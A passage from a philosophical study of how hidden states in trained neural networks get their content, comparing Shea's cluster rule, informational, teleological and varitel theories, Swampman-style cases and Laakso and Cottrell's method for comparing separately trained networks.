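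The conditions from the generalisation argument give a better answer. Given new oranges on white plates, the plate-sensitive network classifies them correctly, and they fall into the old cluster. But they fall into it because of the plate, which has nothing to do with the task, so the last condition fails and the cluster gets no content. The conditions therefore have to be applied first, and the five steps only to clusters that meet them. On this version of the theory, the plate-sensitive network's only mistake about the lemon is at the output.

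The theory therefore requires more than the rule suggests. We can't tell from the eleven training points why new samples fall into a cluster. To find out, we need to test the network on photographs in which the fruit and the plate appear separately, or examine its weights. Inputs that were never in the training set are therefore relevant to whether its clusters have content.

It also creates an awkward asymmetry. When a network fails on new samples, as in the story of the tank detector, Shea explains the failure by its sensitivity to the wrong property. This closely resembles his explanation of success, since both cite a property that the samples in a cluster share. That raises the question of why the cited property is a content in one case but not in the other. A possible answer is that correlational information is enough to explain a wrong output, and that only repeated success calls for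 content. But then the cluster carries information about *white plate* without ever representing it, however well that property predicts what the network will do.

The grey patches are a harder case. In the first patch network, both hidden units give the two patches equal weight, so the hidden activity depends only on total brightness. *The patches differ* passes all three tests for the mixed cluster, and with that content the hidden layer is wrong about two identical grey patches. But new pairs fall into that cluster because their total brightness is near 1. Total brightness, unlike a plate, is connected with the task, because when every patch is either dark or bright, a total near 1 means that there is one of each. If that connection is enough for relevance, *total brightness near 1* also passes the tests, and with that content the hidden layer is right about the grey patches. The rule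 doesn't decide between the two contents, because it doesn't specify whether a relevant connection has to hold for every possible input or only for the kind used in training.

The rule works better for the second patch network, where pairs with a much brighter right patch form their own cluster. The property *right patch much brighter* is common to these pairs, distinguishes them from other pairs, and is constitutively relevant to whether the patches differ. The rule can therefore assign different contents to two networks with the same task, which the task alone could not do.

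### Disjunctive properties

"Citrus or avocado" is also true of every sample in the citrus cluster and of none outside it. If the cluster represented that, the avocado would not count as a mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. Shea discusses a version with colours: suppose one cluster contains only red samples and another only blue ones. One could say that the red cluster represents *red or blue or green or yellow* and the blue cluster *red or blue or green or purple*. Each property is true of all the samples in its cluster, and the two properties are different.

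If "distinctive" is read strictly, this suggestion fails, because every blue sample also has the property proposed for the red cluster. Shea evidently intends a weaker requirement, that the contents of two clusters only have to differ from each other. But the strict reading doesn't solve the problem, because *red or green* is true of every red sample and of no blue one. Something else has to exclude it.

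Shea uses the relevance test to exclude disjunctive contents such as *citrus or avocado*. He holds that arbitrary disjunctions don't enter into causal laws and so can't be causally or constitutively relevant to anything. Only *natural* properties are candidates for the content. He borrows one account of these from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose "substances" are things we can learn something about in one encounter that will hold in the next. If one cat likes fish, others probably will, because cats share a history. Printed copies of Magna Carta resemble one another because they descend from the same original. *Citrus* fits this account well, but *citrus or avocado* doesn't, since learning about lemons is no guide to avocados.

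Shea adds that everyone needs some such distinction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with "grue", which applies to things first examined before a certain future date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue, but that is no reason to expect emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. A theory of induction has to treat *green* and *grue* differently, and Shea's theory of content can use whatever distinction explains why.

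This division of labour is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the borrowed distinction. Whether people eat a fruit's skin depends partly on custom, and the fruits whose skins they discard are a mixed group. Because people copy each other's habits, the group might have enough unity for Millikan's account. But the content assigned to a cluster would still depend on how much unity we require a property to have.

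### Content borrowed from the trainer

The rule takes the trainer's meaning for the outputs as given. Suppose a second trainer uses the same twelve photographs, starting weights and targets, but wants to know whether a hard frost would kill the plant. Citrus and banana plants get a high target, and apple, plum, pear and grape plants get a low one. Training produces exactly the same network, although its outputs mean something different to the second trainer.

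The rule nevertheless assigns it different contents. The cluster near (0.1, 0.1) now represents *from a frost-hardy plant* instead of *has a skin that people eat*. For the citrus cluster, the rule now excludes *bitter, oily rind* because a rind has no bearing on frost, so *citrus* is the only candidate left from the table. A critic could object that a hidden state's content shouldn't depend on what someone else is thinking.

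Shea accepts the dependence. He doesn't claim that networks have original intentionality, meaning that isn't derived from anyone else's, and he treats hidden content as derived from output content. He argues that getting from the outputs to the hidden layer is progress in itself. The argument from generalisation suggests a stronger defence. Whether an output is correct also depends on the trainer, and the contents are meant to explain correct outputs. The network's output for the pear is correct for one trainer because people eat the skin, and for the other because pear trees survive frost. These are different successes, so it isn't surprising that they have different explanations.

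The defence works only where there is a trainer. For a brain, Shea suggests that purposes due to evolution could take the trainer's place.

### Representations or relays

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, raises a more basic doubt. His "job description challenge" requires anyone who calls a physical state a representation to explain how it functions as one in its system. A theory of content doesn't meet this challenge, because it assumes that the state is a representation and explains only what the state is about. Hidden states in connectionist models respond reliably to certain stimuli and then affect other states. Ramsey doesn't consider this a representational role, and he would call such states "relay circuits or causal mediators". He thinks the models may still be good accounts of how minds work, but ones that don't involve representations.

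Ramsey is selective in his scepticism. He accepts representations in classical computational theories, where symbols are parts of an inner model and stand in for parts of what is modelled. He also need not deny that representations respond to things. According to a contributor to the online discussion *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, he claims only that indication or causal mediation is not sufficient by itself for representation.

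Shea's thesis, which came out four years before the book, already answers the sceptic who would predict outputs without mentioning content. Part of the answer is that training changed the network's internal organisation because the training samples had a certain property, and the changed network succeeds with new samples because they have it too. Calling the cluster a relay is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the relay formed or why it keeps working.

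Simpler devices have a similar history, however. Engineers might adjust a smoke alarm until it goes off in a series of test fires. It then goes off in new fires because they too give off smoke, and smoke is relevant to whether there is a fire. The alarm meets close counterparts of all four conditions, so a current inside it would seem to represent smoke. Some philosophers would accept that, but a sceptic like Ramsey would take it to suggest that the conditions are too easy to meet.

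*Representation Re-construed* tries to defend the idea that reliable responses can be representations by adding the background condition that scientists ascribe such representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This condition excludes smoke alarms. It would also exclude most artificial networks, unless researchers were thinking of them as models of an animal, so it doesn't much help a theory about networks in general.

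The argument from generalisation shows that a property such as *citrus* helps explain why the fruit-sensitive network succeeds. A sceptic could accept this and still hold that the cluster merely covaries with citrus. The rule adds a standard, fixed by the training samples and the task, that makes it an error if an avocado later activates the cluster. But once training is over, nothing in the network depends on that standard. The same activity would produce the same output whether or not anyone called it an error, so this part of Ramsey's challenge remains unanswered.

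### Where a cluster ends

Suppose unit A responds partly to the fruit and partly to the plate. The lemon on a black plate might then be at (0.5, 0.1), about 0.40 from the centre of the citrus cluster and 0.42 from the centre of the edible-skin cluster. The output is 0.73, which is correct but not very confident. Whether the hidden layer represented the lemon as citrus depends on where the citrus cluster ends, which the rule doesn't specify.

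Shea replies that borderline cases don't undermine clear ones. He compares clusters with voltages in a digital computer, where any voltage from 0 to 1.4, say, counts as a 0 and anything higher counts as a 1. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because the position of a point within a cluster can affect later processing. It also doesn't provide a boundary, since nobody chooses the edge of a cluster the way a computer's designer chooses the threshold. In a milder version of his theory, only the centres of clusters are basic vehicles, and every other pattern gets its content as a combination of them. The lemon's content would then be a mixture of *citrus* and *edible skin*, and it isn't clear when such a mixture is true.

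He also suggests a refinement he calls processing topography analysis. The researcher measures how much a small move changes the next layer, rather than the plain distance between points, and looks for places where the response changes sharply. Clusters with no sharp change between them become candidates for merging. Differences in the patch network's extra unit would then not count, because its outgoing weights were zero.

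In the fruit network, however, the refinement changes the contents. The output depends only on A + B, which stays at 1 along a straight line from the citrus cluster at (0.9, 0.1) to the banana cluster at (0.1, 0.9). The output therefore stays at 0.99 with no sharp change, which makes the two clusters candidates for merging. Shea adds that the final division should favour simple, non-disjunctive contents. The merged cluster would represent *has a skin that people discard*, which is simple enough, and the avocado would no longer be misrepresented.

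The fruit network therefore has a citrus representation on only one of the two measures of closeness. Since the contents are supposed to explain correct outputs, there is a good case for the measure that tracks effects on the output, and on that measure *citrus* describes a difference that the network doesn't use. That difference could become useful later, since, as Shea points out, another system could connect to the same hidden layer and use its clusters for a different purpose. For example, a system that sorted fruit for marmalade would need to separate the oranges from the bananas.

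Some properties have no cluster for the rule to apply to. Nationality in Hinton's family-tree network was probably a direction without clusters of its own. Shea is willing to treat the directions found by principal component analysis as vehicles. But many different sets of directions can describe the same points equally well, so he requires most of the chosen directions to correspond to regions that a cluster occupies. Under that requirement, a network could systematically use a property to reach its answers and still not represent it, because its hidden states don't form clusters.

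## Which theories of content let both factors count

Shea's rule is one way to combine the two factors, but it covers only clusters in trained networks. Philosophers developed most other theories of content for animals and people, and those theories can apply to any internal state. Some start from a state's causes and others from its effects.

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, is a good test for these theories. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that its hidden activity, when averaged, divides into a vowel region and a consonant region. We assume here that individual states divide the same way. Activity in the vowel region might represent that the middle letter of the input stands for a vowel sound, or that it is *a*, *e*, *i*, *o* or *u*. The *y* of "my" distinguishes the two, because it stands for a vowel sound but isn't one of the five letters. If this *y* produces activity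 in the consonant region, the hidden layer has made a mistake if the regions represent sounds, but not if they represent spelling.

### Starting from inputs

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that a condition holds only if the probability of the condition, given the state, is 1. Information in this sense can't be false. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state's content is whatever it carries information about during a learning period, so later occurrences of the state can be false. Marius Usher's theory (2001) does not require certainty. It holds that a state represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information.

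On both theories, a hidden layer's content comes from its inputs. Training matters because it produces the correlations between inputs and activations and, for Dretske, because it sets the period in which those correlations fix content. What the trainer wanted the network to output does not directly affect content.

Suppose we run 1,000 letters through NETtalk, none of them silent. In 380 cases the letter is one of the five vowel letters and stands for a vowel sound, in 20 it is a *y* that stands for a vowel sound, and the other 600 letters stand for consonants. V occurs for all 380 and for 10 of the 20 *y*'s. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another on average, is 0.90 bits between V and vowel sounds and 0.89 bits between V and the five vowel letters. If V occurred for 9 of the *y*'s instead of 10, it would have more mutual information with the letters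 than with the sounds. On this measure, a single *y* elsewhere in the sample could therefore determine whether the hidden layer is wrong about "my".

In the thesis, Shea considers counting only the samples used to train a network. This has a good chance of giving the right contents, at least for the outputs. But the trainer chose those samples with a task in mind, so the theory would tacitly rely on the trainer's intentions.

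Fodor tried to identify the one correlation that determines a state's meaning by asking what would happen without the others. A horse on a dark night can trigger the same state as a dog. If dogs didn't trigger that state, horses wouldn't either, but dogs would still trigger it if horses didn't. The connection with horses depends asymmetrically on the connection with dogs, so the state means *dog*.

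Shea applies this theory to NETtalk. After training, V correlates with both vowels and certain letter shapes. The network came to respond to those shapes only because doing so helped it produce the right phoneme, so the correlation with shapes plausibly depends on the one with vowels, and V therefore means *vowel*.

However, the dependence also seems to run the other way. If we altered the trained network so that it no longer responded to the letters, but left its training history as it was, it would no longer respond to vowels either, since letters are all it receives. Shea reasons the same way about newborn babies, who tend to look at moving patterns of blobs arranged roughly like a face. He argues that on Fodor's theory they don't yet represent faces, because their ability to detect faces seems to depend on their ability to detect blobs. By the same reasoning, V would represent letters.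 Shea admits that it isn't clear how to assess the counterfactuals.

Shea's more basic objection in the thesis is that the counterfactuals about a trained output are true because someone trained the network to make that output go with a certain property. Fodor may have correctly described how contentful states behave, but his theory doesn't mention the training that explains this behaviour in a network.

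### Starting from outputs

According to success semantics, a state's content is the condition under which the actions it causes succeed. Papineau illustrates a version of this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. Each call is true when the response it causes would help the hearer survive.

Success needs an independent standard, because if a state's content were whatever its actions brought about, the state could never be false. Papineau takes the standard from evolution and applies it to desires first. The desire for food has the function of getting the animal to eat, so eating satisfies it. Beliefs then get their content from the desires they work with. The belief that there is a river behind the hill sends a thirsty animal over the hill and keeps away one that fears crocodiles. The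 river's presence makes both actions succeed, so that is what the belief represents.

Shea observes that one could reverse this derivation by starting from the contents of beliefs and identifying each desire by the result its actions produce when the beliefs are true. Starting from desires may make content easier to explain in natural terms, but the symmetry suggests that a belief's content should also reflect the circumstances that produce it.

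In NETtalk, an output is correct if it matches the trainer's phoneme. Activity in region V leads to different vowel phonemes depending on where in the region it lies. In all the correct cases, the letter stands for a vowel sound. This favours a content about sound over one about spelling, because a vowel output can be correct for the *y* in "my".

Ruth Millikan (1984) also gave a role to the mechanism that produces a state. Her theory is teleological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories hold that content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. These functions usually come from natural selection. In Millikan's theory, a producer makes the state and a consumer acts on it. Acting on the state helped the animal's ancestors only when some condition held, and that condition is the state's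 content. The producer's function is to make the state only when the condition holds. It can be quite unreliable at this, as long as the successes were useful enough for selection to preserve the system.

On Millikan's theory, states that have never occurred before can also have content. A honeybee returning to the hive dances at an angle to the vertical that matches the direction of nectar relative to the sun. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees, Shea explains, such a dance would have the function of sending other bees off at that angle to the sun, because selection acted on the general relationship between dances and directions. A hidden state that no training sample produced could get its content in the same way.

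If training takes the place of natural selection, the weights leading into NETtalk's hidden layer are the producer and the weights leading out of it are the consumer. V's content is again that the letter stands for a vowel sound.

### Why look both ways

It is less obvious why the producer should matter, since the consumer already determines when the action succeeds. Carolyn Price (2001) described a system that produces internal states at random and then acts on them systematically. Its actions sometimes suit the circumstances by chance, so its states have success conditions. Price expects us to agree that these states still don't represent anything.

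We can build a similar case in NETtalk by replacing the hidden state for each letter with the state for another letter drawn at random. The output weights still turn V into a vowel phoneme, and that output is correct only if the letter stands for a vowel sound. But if 40% of letters stand for vowel sounds, V coincides with one only 40% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Shea uses Price's case to argue that a theory of content should consider both inputs and outputs. If content depended on outputs alone, we could infer from a state's content what its actions would achieve if the state were true, but we would have no reason to expect it to be true, so we couldn't predict what the system will achieve. That prediction is justified only if the state's producer is sensitive to the relevant condition.

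Success conditions are also too common to distinguish representations from other things. A heart pumps successfully only if the body contains enough blood, but nobody concludes that a heartbeat represents blood volume.

Inputs alone aren't enough to determine content either, because a state that represents everything that can cause it can never be wrong. Shea finds support for considering both a state's causes and its effects in a classic study of the frog's eye by Lettvin and colleagues (1959). They found cells that fire when small, dark, moving objects appear. The case for calling these cells bug detectors also relied on the fact that their firing led the frog to try to catch a bug.

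Shea considers these arguments strongly suggestive but not conclusive. A defender of informational theories could still try to show that correlations alone determine content, although Roche and Sober's results make success less likely.

The argument from Price's case also has a gap. It suggests that a state must be sensitive to inputs to represent anything, but it doesn't show that inputs help determine *what* the state represents, because the random version of NETtalk has the same success conditions as the original. The second patch network does show this, because its states for a brighter left patch and a brighter right patch share the success condition *the patches differ*, and only their inputs distinguish them.

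### States that learning selects

Dretske returned to the problem in 1988 with a theory that lets both factors count. Suppose an animal has an internal state that already occurs when a peanut is on its left. Reaching left in that state gets the animal a peanut, so learning connects the state to the reach. Learning makes this connection because the state indicates a peanut on the left, and that then becomes the state's content.

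This resembles training but doesn't quite fit NETtalk, where there was no V for learning to recruit because training shaped the weights into and out of the hidden layer together. Shea makes the same point about artificial networks in general, in which correlations can develop while the system is learning to use them. He adds that Dretske's account applies straightforwardly only when learning connects a single state to behaviour, whereas in brains a great many states interact.

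Shea's infotel semantics (*Consumers need information*, 2007) keeps Millikan's consumers and adds a condition on inputs. A state carries information about many things, and its content is the correlation that explains why the system evolved or learned to behave as it does. Shea adds this condition partly because contents are supposed to explain success. If "true" just means that the conditions for success hold, then saying that an animal succeeded because its representation was true explains very little.

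Shea points out that after NETtalk is trained, its two hidden regions correlate with vowels and consonants, and the output layer uses this difference to choose a phoneme. The region that correlates with vowels therefore represents vowels. Infotel semantics and Fodor's theory differ about newborns. On infotel semantics, the state that makes a baby look at face-like blobs already represents, very roughly, that there is a face to look at, because it plausibly has the function of helping the baby learn about faces.

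### Task functions and explanatory information

Shea's 2018 book develops these ideas into varitel semantics, which allows for several kinds of function and several kinds of relation between internal states and the world. For states that represent by correlation, Shea needs three definitions:

- An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. In addition, either natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival must have stabilised it, or someone must have designed the system to produce it.
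- *Exploitable correlational information* is correlational information that holds throughout some region for a single underlying reason, so that the state always raises, or always lowers, the probability of the condition there.
- *Unmediated explanatory information* is exploitable correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system's components, by carrying out an algorithm, perform its task functions.

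If a component carries unmediated explanatory information about a condition, it represents that condition.

Shea imagines a small device that runs along a line to a charger. If the charger is at position 8, one component, *t*, holds the value 8, and another, *r*, tracks the device's own position. A third computes the difference, *t* − *r*, and sets the speed. When the device is at position 3, the difference is 5, so the device moves towards the charger until the difference reaches zero. If *r* reads one unit too high, the difference reaches zero at position 7, and the device stops short because *r* misrepresents the device's position.

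If a lamp shines from one end of the line, *r* also correlates with brightness. But brightness helps explain how the device reaches the charger only because it correlates with position. Its role in the explanation is mediated by position, so *r* represents position rather than brightness.

Shea also applies the theory to ALCOVE, a network that learns to sort objects into two categories. Each of its hidden units responds to a particular object from training. The unit's activity correlates most strongly with a pattern on the input units, less strongly with the object's visible features, still less with the object's identity, and least with its category. ALCOVE performs its task by first recognising the object and then assigning it to a category, so the object's identity is the natural candidate for the unit's content, even though the unit's activity correlates more strongly with the input pattern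 and the visible features.

Shea offers a fallible test for content. The researcher looks for the correlation that would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger and most impair it if it were weaker. In the sample of 1,000 letters, V did not occur for 10 of the 20 *y*'s that stand for vowel sounds. If V occurred for those too, its correlation with vowel sounds would be perfect, and NETtalk would probably get more phonemes right. If V stopped occurring for the other 10, its correlation with the five vowel letters would be perfect, and NETtalk would probably do worse. By this test V represents vowel sounds, so the hidden layer is wrong about "my", and the mistake doesn't depend on counting *y*'s elsewhere.

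The case of two grey patches remains difficult because the mixed cluster in the first patch network could represent either that the patches differ or that their total brightness is near 1. Brightness helps to explain correct outputs only because it correlated with a difference between the patches in training. This mediated role favours the content *the patches differ*, in which case the hidden layer misrepresents two grey patches. But Shea also holds that an algorithm usually explains more if its stages have different contents. That favours a first stage that represents total brightness and a second that represents a difference, in which case the hidden layer is correct about the grey patches. Shea accepts that some contents are indeterminate, and the cluster's content may be one of them.

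### What "two-factor theory" usually means

Philosophers mostly use the name "two-factor theory" for a different idea, which Ned Block defended in 1986. On this view, a thought has an internal role, made up of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other thoughts, and a relation to things in the outside world. V's internal role would be its place between patterns on the input and output units, and its external relation would be to vowel sounds or letters. Training would matter as the cause of the internal role. Block's two factors therefore don't correspond to the input factor and the task factor.

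Other theories use both inputs and outputs but assign them to different kinds of state. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers mentions his own theory, which relies on something like information for perception and inferential role for thought. This division doesn't help much with a hidden layer, since nobody has established whether its states are more like perceptions or thoughts.

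### A network with no history

The task factor usually depends on the past, since training is over by the time anyone asks what a state represents. Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would, but has never learned anything and has no ancestors. Theories that base content on history imply that Swampman has no thoughts.

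The counterpart for a network is one whose random weights happen to match those of the trained NETtalk exactly, so the two networks produce the same output for every input. The objection is that a system's present state determines what it will do next, so it is hard to see why content should depend on the past.

Shea notes that calling Swampman wildly improbable doesn't answer the underlying question about the past. Millikan compares content to biological species, which biologists define partly by ancestry because doing so supports useful generalisations. Shea thinks this mainly shows that a system's history is good *evidence* about its contents. Papineau replies that the theory describes what content turns out to be in the actual world, where the systems that behave as if they had thoughts do so because of their evolutionary history.

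Shea's own reply is that if contents explain how success in training carries over to new samples, the accidental NETtalk has no such success to explain, because without a training set no sample counts as new. A researcher could still collect the samples it gets right and label its hidden clusters by the usual rule, but there would be less reason to regard the labels as genuine contents. Shea also points out that a duplicate's states could be about different things in different surroundings. For example, a program designed to play chess could direct a military campaign if someone connected it to the right inputs and outputs. When we assume that the accidental NETtalk is pronouncing English, we are relying on the history of the original.

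Varitel semantics makes the consequence easier to accept, because survival and learning count as history too. Shea imagines two swamp macaques, one that reaches for grapes and another that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither is making a mistake. Once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, getting them has helped it survive and has reinforced its reaching, so its internal states begin to have content.

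The accidental NETtalk could never acquire content this way if its weights stayed fixed, because it would neither learn nor need to survive. Its states could at most mean what a user decided they meant. An ordinary copy of a trained network differs because the original's training explains why the copy has its weights.

### Before training

Like Swampman, an untrained network has no history. Shea holds that the hidden states of an untrained NETtalk carry information but have no content, because no correlation has yet helped the network to succeed. On his view, training turns some of this information into content.

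Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new basic concept. He thought that learning is testing hypotheses, and that a learner can't test a hypothesis about vowels without already being able to represent vowels. He concluded that most concepts are innate. Shea replies that training uses correlations to adjust weights, without forming a hypothesis. NETtalk's input layer represents letters throughout, and these are part of what causes the network to represent the category *vowel*, but the network doesn't infer the category from them or define it in terms of them.

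Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleological theories can explain what a state represents, but not how a system first came to have representations. Wu accepts that natural selection needs no prior representation, but objects that on these theories only states that already guide behaviour in the right way are eligible for content, so the theories take that organisation for granted. Wu thinks Dretske's learning period and Shea's 2018 theory face the same difficulty.

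The charge is only partly right about NETtalk. Before training, the hidden layer already has a consumer, since the output weights respond to whatever it does. But we can describe those weights as a set of multiplications, without mentioning content. Training then adjusts them until they respond to V in a way that suits vowels. This account doesn't assume that the hidden layer already represents something, only that the outputs have a meaning, which the trainer gave them. So it doesn't explain how representation could first arise.

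The two sides also disagree about what needs explaining. Wu wants to explain states whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. Hidden activations are among Wu's examples of "statistical encoding", which captures regularities in data but may not meet this condition. NETtalk's output errors affect it only during training, and V never had a target of its own. So V could have content by Shea's standards without being the kind of representation Wu wants to explain.

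### The task of a next-word predictor

These questions arise again for large language models because they are first trained to predict text. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that theories which tie content to the outside world can apply to AI systems once we remove the theories' human-specific features. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein asked whether language models have beliefs and desires, and treated the reduction of loss in training as a source of function.

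Chalmers divides the principles behind most theories of content into those about information, which concern a state's causes, and those about use, which concern its effects. He notes that neither kind seems enough by itself, because information works less well for abstract concepts such as addition and use often leaves content indeterminate. Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation in language models combine the two by requiring that a hidden state carry information about a property and that the model use that information. Harding also requires that the state be able to misrepresent the property. Chalmers regards this last requirement as a test of a theory's adequacy, not as something that helps determine content.

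A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property off hidden activity, tests whether the activity carries information about that property. An intervention changes the activity to test whether the network uses that information. Neither method identifies the training task, and both Harding's notion of use and Shea's notion of a task function depend on what that task was.

The training procedure gives the narrowest description of the task. If the model assigns probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, its loss is −ln *p*, which is about 1.6 when *p* is 0.2 and 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. If most of the training text says, wrongly, that bats are blind, a hidden state that makes "blind" more likely after "bats are" will reduce the loss. That state could represent the true claim that people write that bats are blind, if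 the task is to predict text, or the false claim that bats are blind, if the task is to state facts.

On varitel semantics, the narrow description seems to favour contents about text. A correlation with facts about bats would help predict words only to the extent that writers get those facts right, so its role would be indirect, like that of brightness in the device on the line.

A model trained to predict text may have hidden states that represent something other than text. Suppose a story says that Ana put a key in a chest and later moved it to a drawer. The key's location affects many possible continuations, however they are worded. If a hidden state tracks the location and later layers use it to choose words, an algorithm that includes *the key is in the drawer* explains these predictions better than a long list of word patterns. As with ALCOVE, an intermediate stage can represent something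 different from the output. It is therefore best to describe the task in the first stage of training as predicting text and to leave open what the hidden states represent.

Chatbots usually go through further training, on human ratings or on problems whose answers a program can check. This training rewards answers that people like or that are correct, which can conflict with predicting typical text. Shea allows one system to have several conflicting task functions. A state that first helped predict what people write about bats might therefore acquire another function if later training rewarded the model for getting the facts right.

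### The theories compared

| Theory | What inputs contribute | What the training task contributes | Content of V in NETtalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) and Usher | The correlations that determine content | Nothing directly; training only creates correlations or marks the learning period | Vowel sound or vowel letter, depending on small differences in correlation |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | A set of correlations, one of which the others depend on | Officially nothing, but training makes the counterfactuals true | Vowel sound if we imagine different training; vowel letter if we imagine a different mechanism |
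| Success semantics, including Papineau's version | Nothing directly | The standard of success for outputs | Vowel sound |
| Millikan's producers and consumers | A producer with the function of responding to the right condition | The past successes that give the consumer its function | Vowel sound, if training can replace natural selection |
| Dretske (1988) | What the state indicates before learning recruits it | The rewards that lead learning to recruit the state | Doesn't quite fit, because V formed during training |
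| Infotel semantics | The correlations from which content comes | The behaviour that the chosen correlation must account for | Vowel sound |
| Varitel semantics | Exploitable correlational information | The task function that this information must explain | Vowel sound |
| Block's two-factor theory | Part of V's internal role, and its relation to the world | Nothing directly; training only causes the internal role | An internal role, plus a relation to vowel sounds or letters that needs a further theory |

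## Comparison of separately trained networks

The two patch networks show that networks with the same task and training samples can have different hidden layers. But both networks are invented, so they don't show how often training leads to such differences. To find out, researchers have to train networks separately and compare their hidden layers. They can't compare the layers unit by unit, because a unit in one network has no particular counterpart in another, and the layers may differ in size.

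Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, avoided this problem by comparing the distances between samples instead of comparing units. Two hidden layers get a high score if samples that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.

### Scoring the patch networks

The researcher runs the same samples through both networks and measures the distance between every two points in each hidden layer. With m samples, each network gives a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The score is the correlation between the two lists:

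r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the distances between the same two samples in the two networks, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated lists score about 0. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly enlarging all the points in a layer doesn't change the score.

Four inputs from the patch networks' training set are enough to show how this works: left brighter (0.9, 0.1), right brighter (0.1, 0.8), both dark (0.1, 0.1) and both bright (1.0, 0.9).

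| Inputs compared | First network | Second network | First network with a copied unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left brighter, right brighter | 0.04 | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| Right brighter, both dark | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| Left brighter, both dark | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Left brighter, both bright | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Right brighter, both bright | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Both dark, both bright | 1.26 | 0.02 | 1.52 |

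For the first and second networks, the numerator is −0.68 and the denominator is 0.80, so the score is −0.85. The two points closest together in one network are the farthest apart in the other, although both networks classify all of these inputs correctly.

The last column comes from adding an exact copy of unit A to the first network and halving the outgoing weights of A and its copy. The outputs stay the same, but the hidden layer now has three units. Its score against the original is 0.95 rather than 1 because differences in A now count twice.

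Shea describes a later version of the test, from 2000, in which Laakso and Cottrell compared only the rank order of the distances. A score of 1 then means that the pairs of samples have the same order, from closest to farthest, in both networks. Spearman's rank correlation, a common measure of this kind, is −0.66 for the two patch networks.

### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell trained their networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with measurements of the light it reflected at different wavelengths. In the first experiment they used 12 of these readings and encoded the samples in four ways:

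- The "real" encoding gave each reading as a number between 0 and 1, which took 12 input units.
- The binary encoding wrote each reading as an eight-digit binary number, which took 96 input units.
- The Gaussian encoding used five units for each reading, each responding most strongly to a different value.
- The sequential encoding gave only the sample's position in the list, with one input unit for each digit. Sample 345 became 0.3, 0.4, 0.5.

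The sequential encoding contains no information about light. A network can still learn from it because the list was in order of colour, beginning with 115 reds and 120 yellows.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They used 523 samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop training. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, used all 61 readings for the real encoding, and trained for less time.

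| Hidden layers compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, three hidden units | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings with one another | Above 0.8 |
| Sequential encoding with the other three | Somewhat lower |
| Real encoding, different sizes from 3 to 10 units | 0.934 on average |
| Sequential encoding, different sizes from 3 to 10 units | 0.934 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding, second experiment | About 0.3 |

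Networks that received the same inputs developed hidden layers that were much more like one another than like those inputs. In the second experiment, the hidden layers' average correlation with their own input patterns was only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the layers were not just copies of the inputs.

The evidence across encodings is weaker. Before any training, the real and Gaussian input patterns had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary patterns had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so it isn't very surprising that training on them produced similar hidden layers. The sequential patterns are a better test because they were almost unrelated to the others, and in the second experiment the score fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell plausibly attribute this to the shorter training, but the sequential networks closely matched one another after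 the same short training. The form of the inputs still made a large difference to the hidden layer when the task and samples were held fixed.

Two networks can also get a high score when their clusters are arranged differently. In the fruit network, citrus fruit lay near (0.9, 0.1), bananas near (0.1, 0.9) and fruit with edible skins near (0.1, 0.1). Suppose that in another network the citrus and edible-skin clusters have swapped places. With different output weights, this network can do the task just as well. The distances between its three cluster centres correlate at −0.5 with those in the fruit network. But if every fruit is exactly at the centre of its cluster, the score for all eleven correctly classified photographs is 0.86, because 15 of the 55 distances are between fruit in the same cluster and are zero in both networks.

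In the colour experiments, about a fifth of the distances are between samples of the same colour. Scores in the 0.8s could therefore arise mostly because every network had learned to separate the colours. With averages of 0.934, the networks can differ less in how they arrange the clusters.

The networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. One unit can't give each colour its own high output, because each output can only rise or only fall as the unit's activity increases, so it can't be high just for a colour in the middle of the range. Two units are enough in principle, because the five colours could be placed at the corners of a pentagon, where a straight line can separate any one from the other four, but training didn't produce such a solution.

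Shea rightly cites the results for these small layers as evidence that networks trained on the same samples don't automatically get high scores, but the results don't tell us much about networks that have *learned* the same task. Shea's other example is more useful for that. Dawson and colleagues (2000) didn't use this measure, but they found that networks trained on the same task could arrive at quite different arrangements of points.

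### State-space semantics

Laakso and Cottrell wanted to defend state-space semantics, the philosopher Paul Churchland's proposal that concepts are positions in an activation space and that nearby positions have similar meanings. This theory would help to explain why people largely agree about which things are alike, and why they recognise a word faster after seeing a related one.

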